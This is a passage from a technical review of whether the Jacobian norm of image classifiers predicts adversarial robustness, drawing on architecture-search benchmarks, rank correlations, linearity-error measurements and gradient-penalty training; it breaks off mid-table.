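The fooling distances of Jakubovitz and Giryes suggest that a Jacobian penalty alone would not change this much at the budget of 8 grey levels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical CIFAR-10 image has an L2 norm of about 29, so their penalised network's fooling distance of 3.42% of the image norm is about 1.0. For a gradient whose entries resemble independent normal draws, the matching L-infinity distance is 1.0/44, or roughly 6 grey levels. The same calculation gives 2 grey levels for their undefended network and 10 for the one with both the penalty and adversarial training. By this estimate, the penalty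 alone nearly tripled the fooling distance but left it below the budget for a typical image. DeepFool overestimates the true distances, so the real figures are probably lower.

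## Correlations across thousands of networks

Many of the networks compared so far differed in how strongly they were trained to reduce their Jacobian norm. To serve as a stability score, the norm must also rank networks that were not trained to reduce it, and testing that requires many such networks.

Neural architecture search tries out many network designs automatically, which provides a large set of networks for testing whether the Jacobian norm predicts adversarial vulnerability. Such a predictor would also be useful in the search itself, because attacking every candidate takes far more computation than measuring its accuracy. Hosseini, Yang and Xie therefore used a Jacobian norm as a search objective in *DSRNA* (2020), reasoning that a network is robust if its outputs change little however an attacker perturbs the input. For L2 attacks, their objective adds up the lengths of the Jacobian's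 rows. They call this sum the Frobenius norm, but the two quantities differ. For the toy Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the sum is 9.40 and the Frobenius norm is 7.07.

### Comparing two rankings

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, measures how far two quantities put the same items in the same order. Take four networks with norms of 2, 4, 5 and 9 and robust accuracies of 50%, 30%, 40% and 10%. They form six pairs. In five of the pairs, the network with the smaller norm is the more robust one. The exception is the pair with norms of 4 and 5. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs that both quantities put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total:

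$$\tau = \frac{1 - 5}{6} = -0.67$$

The τ between a good stability measure and robust accuracy is therefore close to −1. If there are no ties, the network with the smaller norm is the more robust of two randomly chosen networks with probability (1 − τ)/2, which here is five in six.

Spearman's coefficient, the other common choice, is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For the same four networks it is −0.8, so the two coefficients are not interchangeable. Neither depends on the units of the norm, as long as every network uses the same ones.

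### The norm across 6,466 architectures

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) tested the norm on every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue that researchers use to compare architecture search methods. Each network repeats a small module with four nodes joined by six edges. Each edge carries one of five operations: a 3 by 3 convolution, a 1 by 1 convolution, average pooling, a direct copy, or nothing. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs, of which 6,466 are distinct. All share one training recipe, which uses random flips and crops but no adversarial examples.

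Jung and colleagues attacked the trained networks with FGSM, 40-step PGD, Square Attack and APGD, one of the self-tuning versions of PGD in AutoAttack. The L-infinity budgets ranged from 0.1 to 8 grey levels. They estimated each network's Jacobian norm before and after training, applying Hoffman and colleagues' random projections to ten batches of 256 images, using both training and test images. With one projection for each of the 2,560 images and moderate variation between images, the error in the norm is about 2%, which is too small to change a ranking of thousands of networks much.

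The norm correlated well with accuracy under FGSM, and under the other attacks when the perturbation budget was small. The correlation weakened as the budget grew, most clearly under APGD. Jung and colleagues concluded that the norm is a good first approach to assessing an architecture's robustness but should be used with caution at larger perturbations.

Robustness varied widely across the networks, leaving much for the norm to explain. The 408 architectures with exactly two 3 by 3 convolutions and no 1 by 1 convolutions all have the same number of parameters, but their accuracy averaged over the attacks ranged from 21% to 40%.

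The APGD results deserve more weight than the PGD results. At a perturbation budget of one grey level, the architectures found by a local search for high clean accuracy kept 41% accuracy under PGD but only 19% under APGD, so PGD missed many adversarial examples. One possible reason is that the formula Jung and colleagues print for PGD pushes each image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which is harder than causing a misclassification of any kind.

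#### Measuring before training

The norm at random initialisation is of interest because an architecture search would ideally avoid training its candidates. However, theory gives little reason to expect this norm to differ between architectures. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in their random ReLU networks, the expected squared length of each logit's gradient is 1, however the layers are arranged. With ten logits, the root-mean-square Frobenius norm is therefore about 3.2 for every design.

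The theorem does not cover direct copies between layers, and average pooling lowers the gradient, so the designs in NAS-Bench-201 can still have different gradient norms at initialisation. But these differences may not last through training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 for each of three ways of shrinking the image inside the network. The average-pooling networks were the most robust, with almost the same clean accuracy as the others. But their gradients grew about tenfold during training, while those of the networks with strided convolutions did not. A norm measured before training would therefore have exaggerated the benefit of average pooling.

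#### The Hessian as an alternative

Jung and colleagues also tested a second-order measure, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which they describe as the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. A large eigenvalue means that the loss curves sharply in some direction. Much like the Jacobian norm, this measure correlated well at small budgets and poorly at large ones. It might have done better at large budgets if curvature were the reason the norm did poorly there.

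This is weaker evidence against curvature than it seems. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so wherever the input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss exists, it is

$$H = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)J$$

where p is the vector of class probabilities. The only curvature in this expression comes from softmax. The rest is the same Jacobian again, so the two measures should behave similarly, and neither reflects how J changes between the image and the decision boundary. Jung and colleagues also computed the eigenvalue with a package designed for optimisation surfaces during training, which are usually functions of the weights. If they applied it in that form, they measured a different Hessian from the one they describe.

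### How much of the fading is a floor effect?

Under a strong enough attack, a network without adversarial training gets nearly every image wrong. When most networks are close to zero accuracy, there is a floor effect, and no measure can correlate strongly with their ranking because their accuracies barely differ.

Ties can greatly reduce the size of τ. Suppose 80% of the networks have a robust accuracy of exactly zero. Then 64% of the pairs are tied, and even a measure that ordered every other pair correctly would have a τ with an absolute value of only 0.36. A common version of τ that corrects for ties would give 0.6.

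Differences between low accuracies can still be informative. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so it is easily distinguished from 2%. But when accuracies are near zero, the highest-ranked networks may be poor classifiers. If all six edges carry nothing, no information from the image reaches the output, and the network predicts the same class every time. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% under any attack. Such a network ranks last on clean accuracy but moves towards the top once an attack has pushed the others below 10%.

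Two of Jung and colleagues' results suggest a substantial floor effect. The architectures that were best on clean images fell to 19% accuracy under APGD with perturbations of just one grey level, and the study tested perturbations of up to eight. Also, architectures that resisted FGSM on one dataset tended to resist it on the others, but under the multi-step attacks the correlation between datasets was close to zero or even negative. If robustness to these attacks barely carries over between datasets, there is little consistent robustness for a general measure of an architecture's stability to predict.

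The floor doesn't explain every failure, because single measures can also fail at budgets where accuracies still vary widely. Under APGD at one grey level, the best architecture kept 54% accuracy. In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) used the same accuracies to test 15 quantities that can be computed without training, including the Jacobian's Frobenius norm. They fitted a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict accuracy at one grey level from these quantities. The table gives its R² on architectures left out of the fit. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean.

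| Accuracy to predict (CIFAR-10) | All 15 quantities | Most important quantity alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 |
| APGD | 0.66 | 0.002 |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 |

All 15 quantities together predicted accuracy under APGD fairly well, so its variation at this budget was not just noise among very low accuracies. However, the most important single quantity predicted clean accuracy well but did not predict APGD accuracy at all. That quantity compares the Jacobians of different images and is higher for networks that respond to the images differently, so it measures how varied the Jacobians are, not how large they are. It did much better on ImageNet16-120, a set of 16 by 16 pixel photographs in 120 classes, with an R² of 0.64 for APGD accuracy and 0.61 for clean accuracy.

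Lukasik and colleagues also found that the correlations weakened from FGSM to PGD to APGD but stayed steady as the budget of a given attack increased. This steadiness is hard to reconcile with the fading that Jung and colleagues described. The discrepancy may arise partly because Lukasik and colleagues plotted absolute values, which can look steady even if a correlation changes sign as the budget grows.

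The floor in robust accuracy therefore probably explains much of the correlation's weakening at eight grey levels and less of it at one or two. Ranking the networks by fooling distance would test this better, because that measure doesn't depend on a fixed perturbation budget.

### Clean accuracy as a confounder

Clean accuracy can explain the good correlation at small budgets. Robust accuracy counts an image as a failure if the network misclassified it before the attack, and an attack with a budget of 0.1 grey levels changes few predictions. In Jakubovitz and Giryes' results, the typical distance needed to fool an undefended CIFAR-10 network is roughly 2 grey levels, 20 times that budget. Robust accuracy at 0.1 grey levels is therefore close to clean accuracy, and anything that predicts one will predict the other.

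Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, provide the figures needed to judge how far this problem extends. They trained the same 6,466 architectures adversarially, using seven-step PGD with a budget of 8 grey levels. Three runs on each of three datasets produced about 58,000 networks. They then compared the accuracies with those of Jung and colleagues' ordinary networks. The table shows Spearman correlations between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with the same budget.

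| Training | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.891 | 0.322 |
| Adversarial | 0.989 | 0.985 |

Among the ordinary networks, FGSM accuracy follows clean accuracy closely even at 8 grey levels, while PGD accuracy does not. The Jacobian norm likewise correlates well with accuracy under FGSM but poorly with accuracy under stronger attacks at large budgets. A measure that predicted only clean accuracy would show the same pattern.

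Suppose, for example, that the norm has a rank correlation of −0.7 with clean accuracy and no separate connection to robustness. Multiplying this by the correlation between clean and robust accuracy gives the norm's expected correlation with robust accuracy, which is −0.7 × 0.891 = −0.62 for FGSM and −0.7 × 0.322 = −0.23 for PGD. The FGSM correlation would look like good evidence that the norm predicts robustness.

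A partial correlation removes the part that clean accuracy explains. Write N for the norm, R for robust accuracy and C for clean accuracy:

$$\rho_{NR\cdot C} = \frac{\rho_{NR} - \rho_{NC}\,\rho_{RC}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{NC}^2)(1-\rho_{RC}^2)}}$$

If the norm had a correlation of −0.7 with both clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy, its partial correlation with FGSM accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy, would be only −0.24. Jung and colleagues compared the norm with robust accuracy directly, so the good correlations they found at small budgets could reflect a link to robustness, to clean accuracy, or to both.

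The drop in accuracy under attack is an alternative measure, but it has its own bias. Once an attack has reduced every network's accuracy to zero, the drop equals the clean accuracy, so the most accurate network looks the least robust. Counting only the images that a network classified correctly before the attack, as Adam and colleagues did, is safer, but it still can't distinguish between networks whose accuracy has fallen to zero.

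#### Adversarially trained architectures

Adversarial training raises the networks' robust accuracy well above the floor. The architecture with the best average robust accuracy in Wu and colleagues' benchmark had 48.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8 grey levels. The rankings also became much more stable, correlating highly across the three datasets. This suggests that the floor made the rankings of ordinary networks unstable, although adversarial training also changes the networks in other ways.

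Clean accuracy has a correlation of 0.985 with PGD accuracy, so it nearly determines the ranking under PGD and leaves little for another predictor to add. When Wu and colleagues ran a local search guided only by the clean accuracy of the adversarially trained networks, it found architectures with an average PGD accuracy of 47.8%. A search guided by PGD accuracy reached 48.1%.

The results also show that a measure's usefulness depends on which networks it is meant to rank. Across architectures, PGD accuracy after adversarial training had a correlation of only 0.382 with PGD accuracy after ordinary training, but 0.970 with clean accuracy after ordinary training. Clean accuracy after ordinary training is therefore the better guide for choosing an architecture to train adversarially. Even a Jacobian norm that perfectly ranked ordinarily trained networks by PGD accuracy would be a poor guide for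 this purpose.

Wu and colleagues tested predictors based on the neural tangent kernel, which is built from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights instead of the pixels. These predictors correlated notably better with the accuracies of adversarially trained networks when computed on attacked images than on clean ones. In Jakubovitz and Giryes' much smaller comparison, the input-output Jacobian norm likewise ranked the networks correctly only on attacked images.

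Clean accuracy is also a confounder for newer predictors. *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong correlation, across several architectures and datasets, between adversarial vulnerability and a related measure, the spectral norm of the Fisher information matrix. How much this norm improves on predictions from clean accuracy alone depends on whether the correlation holds among equally accurate networks.

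### The norm and ordinary test accuracy

Clean accuracy can confound the comparison only if it is related to the norm. The largest body of evidence on this comes from Novak and colleagues, who trained thousands of fully connected networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks had up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer, and varied in activation function, initialisation, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. Nearly all their comparisons used only networks that fitted their training set perfectly or almost perfectly, including 2,160 trained on CIFAR-10. For these networks, the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) nearly equals the error rate on test images.

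On all four datasets, networks with a smaller average norm had a smaller gap. Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differed in a single choice. Each of four choices reduced both the gap and the norm: training on the true labels instead of random ones, augmenting the data, using ReLU units instead of a saturating alternative, and training on small batches instead of the full dataset.

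Novak and colleagues distinguish this average-case result from research on adversarial examples, which concerns "highly specific perturbations". Their result is a reason for caution when interpreting a correlation between the norm and robust accuracy, because it shows that the norm can correlate with accuracy across thousands of networks without any attack.

The relation was much less regular for individual images. The images with the largest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. A small norm at one image therefore doesn't guarantee a correct prediction.

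#### Before or after softmax

Novak and colleagues note that the Jacobian norm predicted test performance better when computed after softmax than when computed on the logits. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, found the opposite for VGG and ResNet convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. The norm's correlation with test loss was 0.116 when the norm was computed after softmax and 0.414 when it was computed before.

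The two groups used different kinds of network and also predicted different quantities. Novak and colleagues predicted a gap in accuracy, whereas Forouzesh and colleagues predicted the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. A network with large logits tends to have a large logit Jacobian and a high loss on the images it gets wrong. The norm of the logit Jacobian could therefore predict the loss by reflecting the scale of the logits, even if it predicted the number of errors poorly.

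Forouzesh and colleagues recommend a simpler measure. They add Gaussian noise to the image, average the resulting change over all the logits, and take the variance of that average. The measure had a correlation of 0.648 with test loss and took less than a tenth of the time to compute. To first order, it is proportional to the squared length of the Jacobian's average row. That row captures only shifts common to all the logits, so the measure does not estimate the Frobenius norm. The higher correlation may come from averaging over the logits, though the noise size and the way images are combined could also contribute. Like Novak and colleagues, they state that they measure average-case robustness, not adversarial robustness.

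### One architecture, many training methods

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a much tighter relation than Jung and colleagues did. They used the opposite design, keeping one architecture with six convolutional layers and varying how they trained it on CIFAR-10. The training methods were penalties on the L1 or L2 norm of the loss gradient, adversarial training with one-step L2 or L-infinity attacks, adversarial training with PGD, and cross-Lipschitz regularisation. For each method, they trained a series of networks with increasing regularisation strength.

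They measured vulnerability as the share of images whose predicted class an attack could change, and compared it with the average norm of the loss gradient, which determines to first order how much a small perturbation can increase the loss. In a plot of one against the other, the networks fell almost on a single curve, regardless of how they were trained. Two networks with the same average gradient norm were about equally vulnerable, even if one was trained on PGD examples and the other without adversarial examples.

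Simon-Gabriel and colleagues repeated the measurement on ten networks trained with the L1 penalty, using one-step attacks, iterative attacks and DeepFool. Some attacks changed many more predictions than others, but vulnerability rose almost linearly with the gradient norm under all of them. The relation also held for CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels to sizes up to 256 by 256, although the slope was slightly lower at the largest size.

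This design partly separates vulnerability from clean accuracy. An image the network already misclassifies counts towards vulnerability only if the attack changes its predicted class, so an inaccurate network does not automatically look vulnerable.

However, the relation was shown only for small perturbations. The budget was 0.5% of the pixel range, or 1.3 grey levels, in the main experiment and only 0.2 grey levels in the experiments on image size. Jung and colleagues also found good correlations at these small budgets. The result does not show that the curve would stay as tight at 8 grey levels.

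Nor is the loss gradient the same as the Jacobian of the logits. With y the correct class and p_c the probability of class c, it is

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L} = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\,(J_c - J_y)$$

The gradient gives most weight to the incorrect classes to which the network assigns high probability, and it shrinks when the network is confident and correct. It therefore contains some information about the logit margin, unlike the Frobenius norm of J. This may be one reason the relation was so close. However, computing the gradient requires labels, and one advantage of the Jacobian norm is that it doesn't.

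#### Training images and test images

During ordinary training on the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images. The gap was large and widened with image size. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that, away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialisation.

Confidence could explain part of the gap. A network becomes very confident on images it has memorised, which shrinks the loss gradient even if the logits stay as sensitive to the pixels. This explanation fits Forouzesh and colleagues' finding that, for the few architectures they checked, their noise-based measure was practically the same on training and test images. If the logit norm behaves similarly, it depends less on the choice of images than the loss gradient does, at least when no penalty acts on the training images.

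#### When accuracy rises and robustness falls

On CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 256 by 256 pixels, the test cross-entropy loss reached its minimum after roughly 40 to 50 epochs and then rose, while the test error kept falling. With little or no adversarial training, continuing past the minimum made the network slightly more accurate but considerably more vulnerable to attack, so stopping at the minimum worked as a mild defence.

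The gradient norm on test images rose along with vulnerability during this period. If it had only tracked clean accuracy, it would have fallen, because the networks were becoming more accurate. This is better evidence of a link to robustness separate from accuracy than a correlation across architectures would be, because the architecture and data stayed the same throughout. However, this result is for the loss gradient, and testing the Frobenius norm in the same way would require measuring the logit Jacobian at each epoch.

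## How far from an image the Jacobian still predicts the response

The Jacobian norm describes a network at one image, but an attack moves the image a finite distance. The correlation between the norm and robust accuracy weakens as the perturbation budget grows, possibly because the network's derivatives change as the image moves. In trained image networks, they usually change substantially within a single grey level. Yet penalising gradients at unperturbed images alone can make a network almost as robust as adversarial training does. The derivatives at an image can therefore help identify the more robust network even when they poorly predict how far an attack will move the outputs.

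### The linearity error

First-order theory predicts that a perturbation ε changes the loss by ε·∇ℒ(x). Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how badly this prediction can fail within a budget b:

$$\gamma(b,x) = \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le b}\big|\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon) - \mathcal{L}(x) - \epsilon\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)\big|$$

This local linearity error limits the effect of any attack within the budget:

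$$|\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon) - \mathcal{L}(x)| \;\le\; |\epsilon\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)| + \gamma(b,x)$$

The bound holds because the actual change equals the predicted change plus the prediction error, and the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. For an L-infinity budget of b, the gradient term is at most b times the L1 norm of the gradient.

If the loss at an image is 0.1, the gradient term is at most 0.2 and the linearity error is 0.1, the loss cannot exceed 0.4 anywhere within the budget. A cross-entropy loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the correct class has a probability above one half, so no attack within the budget can succeed. If the linearity error were 10, the bound would be 10.3 despite the same small gradient, which is too high to rule out a successful attack.

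Both situations occur in practice. Qin and colleagues adversarially trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, using between 1 and 16 PGD steps to find each training perturbation, and measured γ on the training images at a budget of 8 grey levels. With one or two steps γ was around 10, and with four or more it was around 0.1. All the networks had clean accuracy between 84% and 88%, but under a strong attack those trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy, while the others had about 46%. Training had made the first two networks' loss surfaces so jagged that a short gradient search failed to find harmful perturbations, which is a form of gradient masking.

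The linearity error is harder to measure than a norm because it requires a search over the whole budget. Qin and colleagues searched with 50 PGD steps, so their values are lower bounds on γ. The computation used for such a search could instead be used to attack the network directly.

### Curvature and kinks

If the loss is smooth, most of the error at small distances comes from the second-order term of its Taylor series:

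$$\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon) \approx \mathcal{L}(x) + \epsilon\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\epsilon^\top H\,\epsilon$$

Here H is the Hessian with respect to the input, and its spectral norm measures how sharply the loss can curve. The gradient term grows in proportion to the length of the perturbation, and the curvature term in proportion to its square. If the gradient has length 1 and the Hessian has a spectral norm of 10, a perturbation of length 0.02 can change the loss by 0.02 through the gradient term and by 0.002 through the curvature term, so the linear prediction is good to 10%. At a length of 0.2, the two terms can be equal. At a length of 2, the curvature term can be ten times the gradient term, although the quadratic approximation may also have failed by then.

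A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its Jacobian changes only where some unit switches on or off. Johnson and Rim (2026) show in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that when a unit turns off, the Jacobian loses a rank-one matrix, the outer product of the outputs' sensitivity to that unit and the unit's own sensitivity to the pixels. One switch may matter little, but a perturbation that causes many switches can reach a point where the Jacobian is quite different from the one at the original image.

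The decision boundary can also curve. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measures this curvature directly in nonlinear networks and discusses a positive correlation between it and adversarial vulnerability. Boundary curvature differs from γ because a boundary can be flat even if the loss changes unevenly between the image and the boundary.

The linearity error and the gradient term are not independent. For cross-entropy loss, Qin and colleagues show that

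$$|\epsilon\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}(x)| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{p_y}\,\big(\gamma(b,x) + |e|\big)}$$

where p_y is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic model of the loss. The reason is that softmax bends the loss whenever a perturbation changes the logits relative to one another, so a loss that stays close to linear leaves little room for the logits to move. If p_y is 0.9, γ is 0.1 and e is negligible, the gradient term is at most 0.47.

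They used this result to motivate training for linearity. A CIFAR-10 network trained only to keep its loss and γ small, with two search steps per image, reached 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 0% for adversarial training with two steps. Their full method, which also penalises the gradient term, reached 47.0% on ImageNet with two search steps and a budget of 4 grey levels, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. They tested the ImageNet networks on only 1,000 images, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a seven-point gap.

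### Measuring the linear regime

In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed measurements of how far the linear prediction holds. They studied image encoders, which turn an image into a list of features called an embedding. In a classifier, the embedding is the input to the final linear layer that produces the logits. They moved each image a distance η along a unit vector u and compared the change in the embedding, Δ, with the linear prediction ηJu, where J is now the Jacobian of the embedding.

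Two numbers summarise the comparison at each distance. The size ratio is the mean squared length of the actual change divided by the mean squared length of the predicted one:

$$r_\eta = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta\|^2/\eta^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|Ju\|^2}$$

The mean cosine is the average cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual changes in the embedding. The size ratio and the mean cosine both equal 1 in the limit of very small perturbations. If the embedding moves twice as far as predicted in exactly the predicted direction, the size ratio is 4 and the cosine is 1.

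When u is equally likely to point in any direction, the denominator is ‖J‖²_F/d, where d is the number of input values. The size ratio is then the factor by which the squared Frobenius norm over- or underestimates the response to random noise of a given size.

The departure scale is the smallest distance at which either the size ratio or the mean cosine falls outside a stated tolerance. At a tolerance of 10%, the size ratio must stay between 0.9 and 1.11, and the mean cosine must be at least 0.9, an angle of about 26 degrees. The size limit is strict, allowing an error of only about 5% in length. At a tolerance of 50%, the size ratio may range from 0.5 to 2, and the mean cosine may fall to 0.5.

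Szymkowiak and colleagues measured seven trained encoders on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, one from each class. They tested 2,048 random directions per image at 17 distances and computed the full Jacobian exactly instead of estimating its norm. They paired each direction with its opposite, which cancels the part of the second-order error that changes sign with the direction. On artificial encoders with known departure scales, the method was accurate to within 2% for every image.

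They express distances in grey levels, using the root-mean-square change per pixel value. The table gives the median departure scales.

| Encoder | Random directions, 10% | Random directions, 50% | Leading singular direction, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.15 | 0.82 | at most 0.0066 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 0.70 | at most 0.0066 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |
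| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 0.15 | 0.74 | about 0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.05 | 0.17 | at most 0.0066 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.60 | at most 0.0066 |

The first three encoders learned from labelled images, the next two from images without labels, and the last two from images paired with text. They include both convolutional networks and transformers, so the short linear regime does not seem specific to one design. In every encoder except DINOv2, the linear prediction typically fails before the perturbation reaches the root-mean-square error introduced by rounding an image to 8 bits, which is about 0.29 grey levels.

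#### The most sensitive direction

According to the linear prediction, a perturbation in the leading singular direction moves the embedding roughly 130 to 220 times as far as a random one of the same length. In four of the encoders, the prediction already failed at the smallest distance tested, 0.0066 grey levels. Near one grey level, the median squared response was between 0.06% and 3.2% of the prediction, so the embedding typically moved less than a fifth of the predicted distance.

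These failures affect the Frobenius norm directly, because a large share of its square comes from a direction in which the linear prediction is accurate only for very small perturbations. At ImageNet resolution √d is 388, so a leading direction 130 to 220 times as sensitive as a random one contributes between about a ninth and a third of the squared norm.

#### Random directions

Under random perturbations, the size ratio instead rises above 1 at first, peaks between 0.66 and 3.7 grey levels, and falls back below 1 between 4 and 20 grey levels. The median peak ranges from 1.3 for ResNet-50 to 8.0 for CLIP. The ratio compares squared distances, so at the peak the output moves 14% farther than the Frobenius norm predicts for ResNet-50 and 2.8 times as far for CLIP.

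For ResNet-50, the norm predicts the size of the response much better than the overall departure scale suggests. The typical ratio between the actual and predicted sizes stays between 0.5 and 2 until about 6.5 grey levels from the image. The direction of the embedding's change departs from the prediction much closer to the image, but the norm does not measure direction.

Szymkowiak and colleagues explain the rise and fall by following the embedding as the perturbation grows. Its total movement is the sum of many small movements, each determined by the Jacobian at that point on the perturbation's path. In the four encoders they examined, the embedding's mean squared speed rose to between 2.3 and 6.3 times its starting value, so the encoders were less sensitive at the clean image than around it. Further out, the embedding kept changing direction, and the small movements partly cancelled.

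The Jacobian also predicts no response in some directions where the network does respond. ResNet-50 turns 150,528 input values into 2,048 features, so the Jacobian predicts no change in at least 98.6% of the input dimensions. But perturbations of around one grey level confined to those dimensions typically move the embeddings of trained encoders as much as the Jacobian predicts for a random direction.

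#### Comparison with attack budgets

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 grey levels limits the largest change to any pixel value, while the departure scales are root-mean-square changes. FGSM changes every value by the full budget, apart from those clipped at black or white, so its root-mean-square change is also about 8 grey levels. This is 26 to 160 times the median departure scales for random directions. PGD can change some values by less, so its root-mean-square change is at most 8 grey levels.

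Comparing the largest pixel changes narrows the gap between the departure scale and the budget. In a random perturbation of an ImageNet-sized image, the largest change is about five times the root mean square. A departure scale of 0.15 grey levels corresponds to a largest change of about 0.7, and the range across the encoders is roughly 0.25 to 1.5. The budget is still at least five times as large. The root-mean-square comparison suits FGSM and PGD better, because they change most pixel values at once. Their directions depend on the gradient, which is a combination of the Jacobian's singular directions. The linear regime is generally shorter in those directions than in random ones.

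These encoders process ImageNet images, so the figures may not carry over exactly to CIFAR-10. Szymkowiak and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 residual networks with between 8 and 218 layers. Before training, the departure scale was inversely proportional to depth, but after training it was nearly the same at every depth. Training also made the departure scales of the ImageNet networks more similar, reducing them from 13.2 to 0.12 grey levels in ConvNeXt-T and from 6.9 to 0.16 in ViT-S/16, but only from 0.26 to 0.15 in ResNet-50. A theory that relies on the linear approximation in random networks may therefore be much less accurate for some trained networks.

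### Adversarial training and the linear regime

Szymkowiak and colleagues tested whether adversarial training lengthens the linear regime, as it should if it works by making a network more linear. They used a family of ResNet-50 networks trained adversarially on ImageNet with L2 budgets from 0.03 to 5. As the budget grew, the predicted mean squared response to random perturbations fell by a factor of about 1,700, so the Frobenius norm fell about 41-fold. The median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels, about the same as without adversarial training.

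Beyond that scale, the prediction became much worse. The peak size ratio rose from 2.6 without adversarial training to 658 at the largest budget, and the peak moved outward from 3.7 to 37 grey levels. The network's response shrank greatly at the image, but away from the image it shrank much less than the Jacobian predicted.

Training with L-infinity budgets of 1, 2 and 4 grey levels raised the departure scale from 0.23 grey levels to 0.46, 0.43 and 0.38 respectively, but a budget of 8 lowered it to 0.09. Training with a budget of 4 also made the linear regime about three times as long in ConvNeXt-T and ViT-S/16. The departure scale remained below one grey level in every case.

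These results can be compatible with the much smaller linearity errors that Qin and colleagues found after multi-step adversarial training, because the linearity error γ is an absolute change in the loss, while the departure scale is relative. Shrinking the linear response and its error by the same factor reduces γ but leaves the departure scale unchanged. Adversarial training can therefore make the error harmless without making the Jacobian proportionally more accurate.

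### A test with DeepFool

DeepFool tests robustness more directly. Its first step is 2% longer than the linear estimate of the distance to the nearest decision boundary, so it would always change the predicted class if that estimate were exact. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that, in four ImageNet classifiers without adversarial training, the first step changed the class for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images.

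In the median image, the step changed the difference between the two class scores by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. The steps were only 0.06 to 0.13 grey levels long, but they were still longer than the departure scale in 77% to 90% of the images. Images with longer steps relative to the departure scale generally needed more iterations. The median was one iteration when the step was no longer than the departure scale, and three or four when it was more than ten times as long.

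For an undefended network, the Jacobian and the margin can give a fair first estimate of the fooling distance, even though they are poor predictors of the response to a perturbation of 8 grey levels. This is another reason to compare the norm with fooling distance instead of robust accuracy at a large fixed budget. The estimate is less reliable for a robust network, because the decision boundary is further from the image but the region where the network is approximately linear may not extend any further.

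The size ratio measurements are limited evidence about classifiers. They were made on embeddings, whereas most of the robustness literature uses the Jacobian norm of the logits. The logits may not depend on some of the directions in which an embedding moves, so their size ratio could be quite different. Szymkowiak and colleagues also did not clip pixel values to the valid range, which affects more of the image at large distances. They did not compare any encoder's Jacobian norm with its robust accuracy, so their results identify a problem with the argument for the norm but do not test how well it ranks networks.

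### Penalising gradients at clean images

Two attempts to train robust classifiers by penalizing derivatives only at clean images suggest that the penalty helps protect against attacks much larger than a fraction of a grey level. It should give little such protection if the derivatives at an image became irrelevant beyond that distance.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, began with a version of the margin bound that allows for nonlinearity. Let m be the lead of the correct class's output over the largest other output, and let ω(b) be the largest amount, over all images and all perturbations of size at most b, by which the linear prediction understates the fall in that lead. No perturbation of size b or less can change the prediction if

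$$m - \omega(b) \;\ge\; b\,\|\nabla m\|_*$$

where the star denotes the dual norm. Robustness thus requires a large lead, a small gradient and a small linearisation error. They could only estimate ω by sampling, so in practice the condition is a heuristic and not a guarantee.

In training, they penalised the squared norm of the loss gradient at each clean image. To save computation, they estimated this penalty from the change in loss over a step of length 0.01 along the gradient. They measured the gradient of the lead, the linearisation error ω and the fooling distance for five CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU units. The table gives L2 values, with ω at a distance of 0.5.

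| Training | Mean gradient | ω(0.5) | Mean fooling distance | Clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.05 | 1.80 | 0.12 | 4.4 |
| Adversarial, 2 grey levels | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
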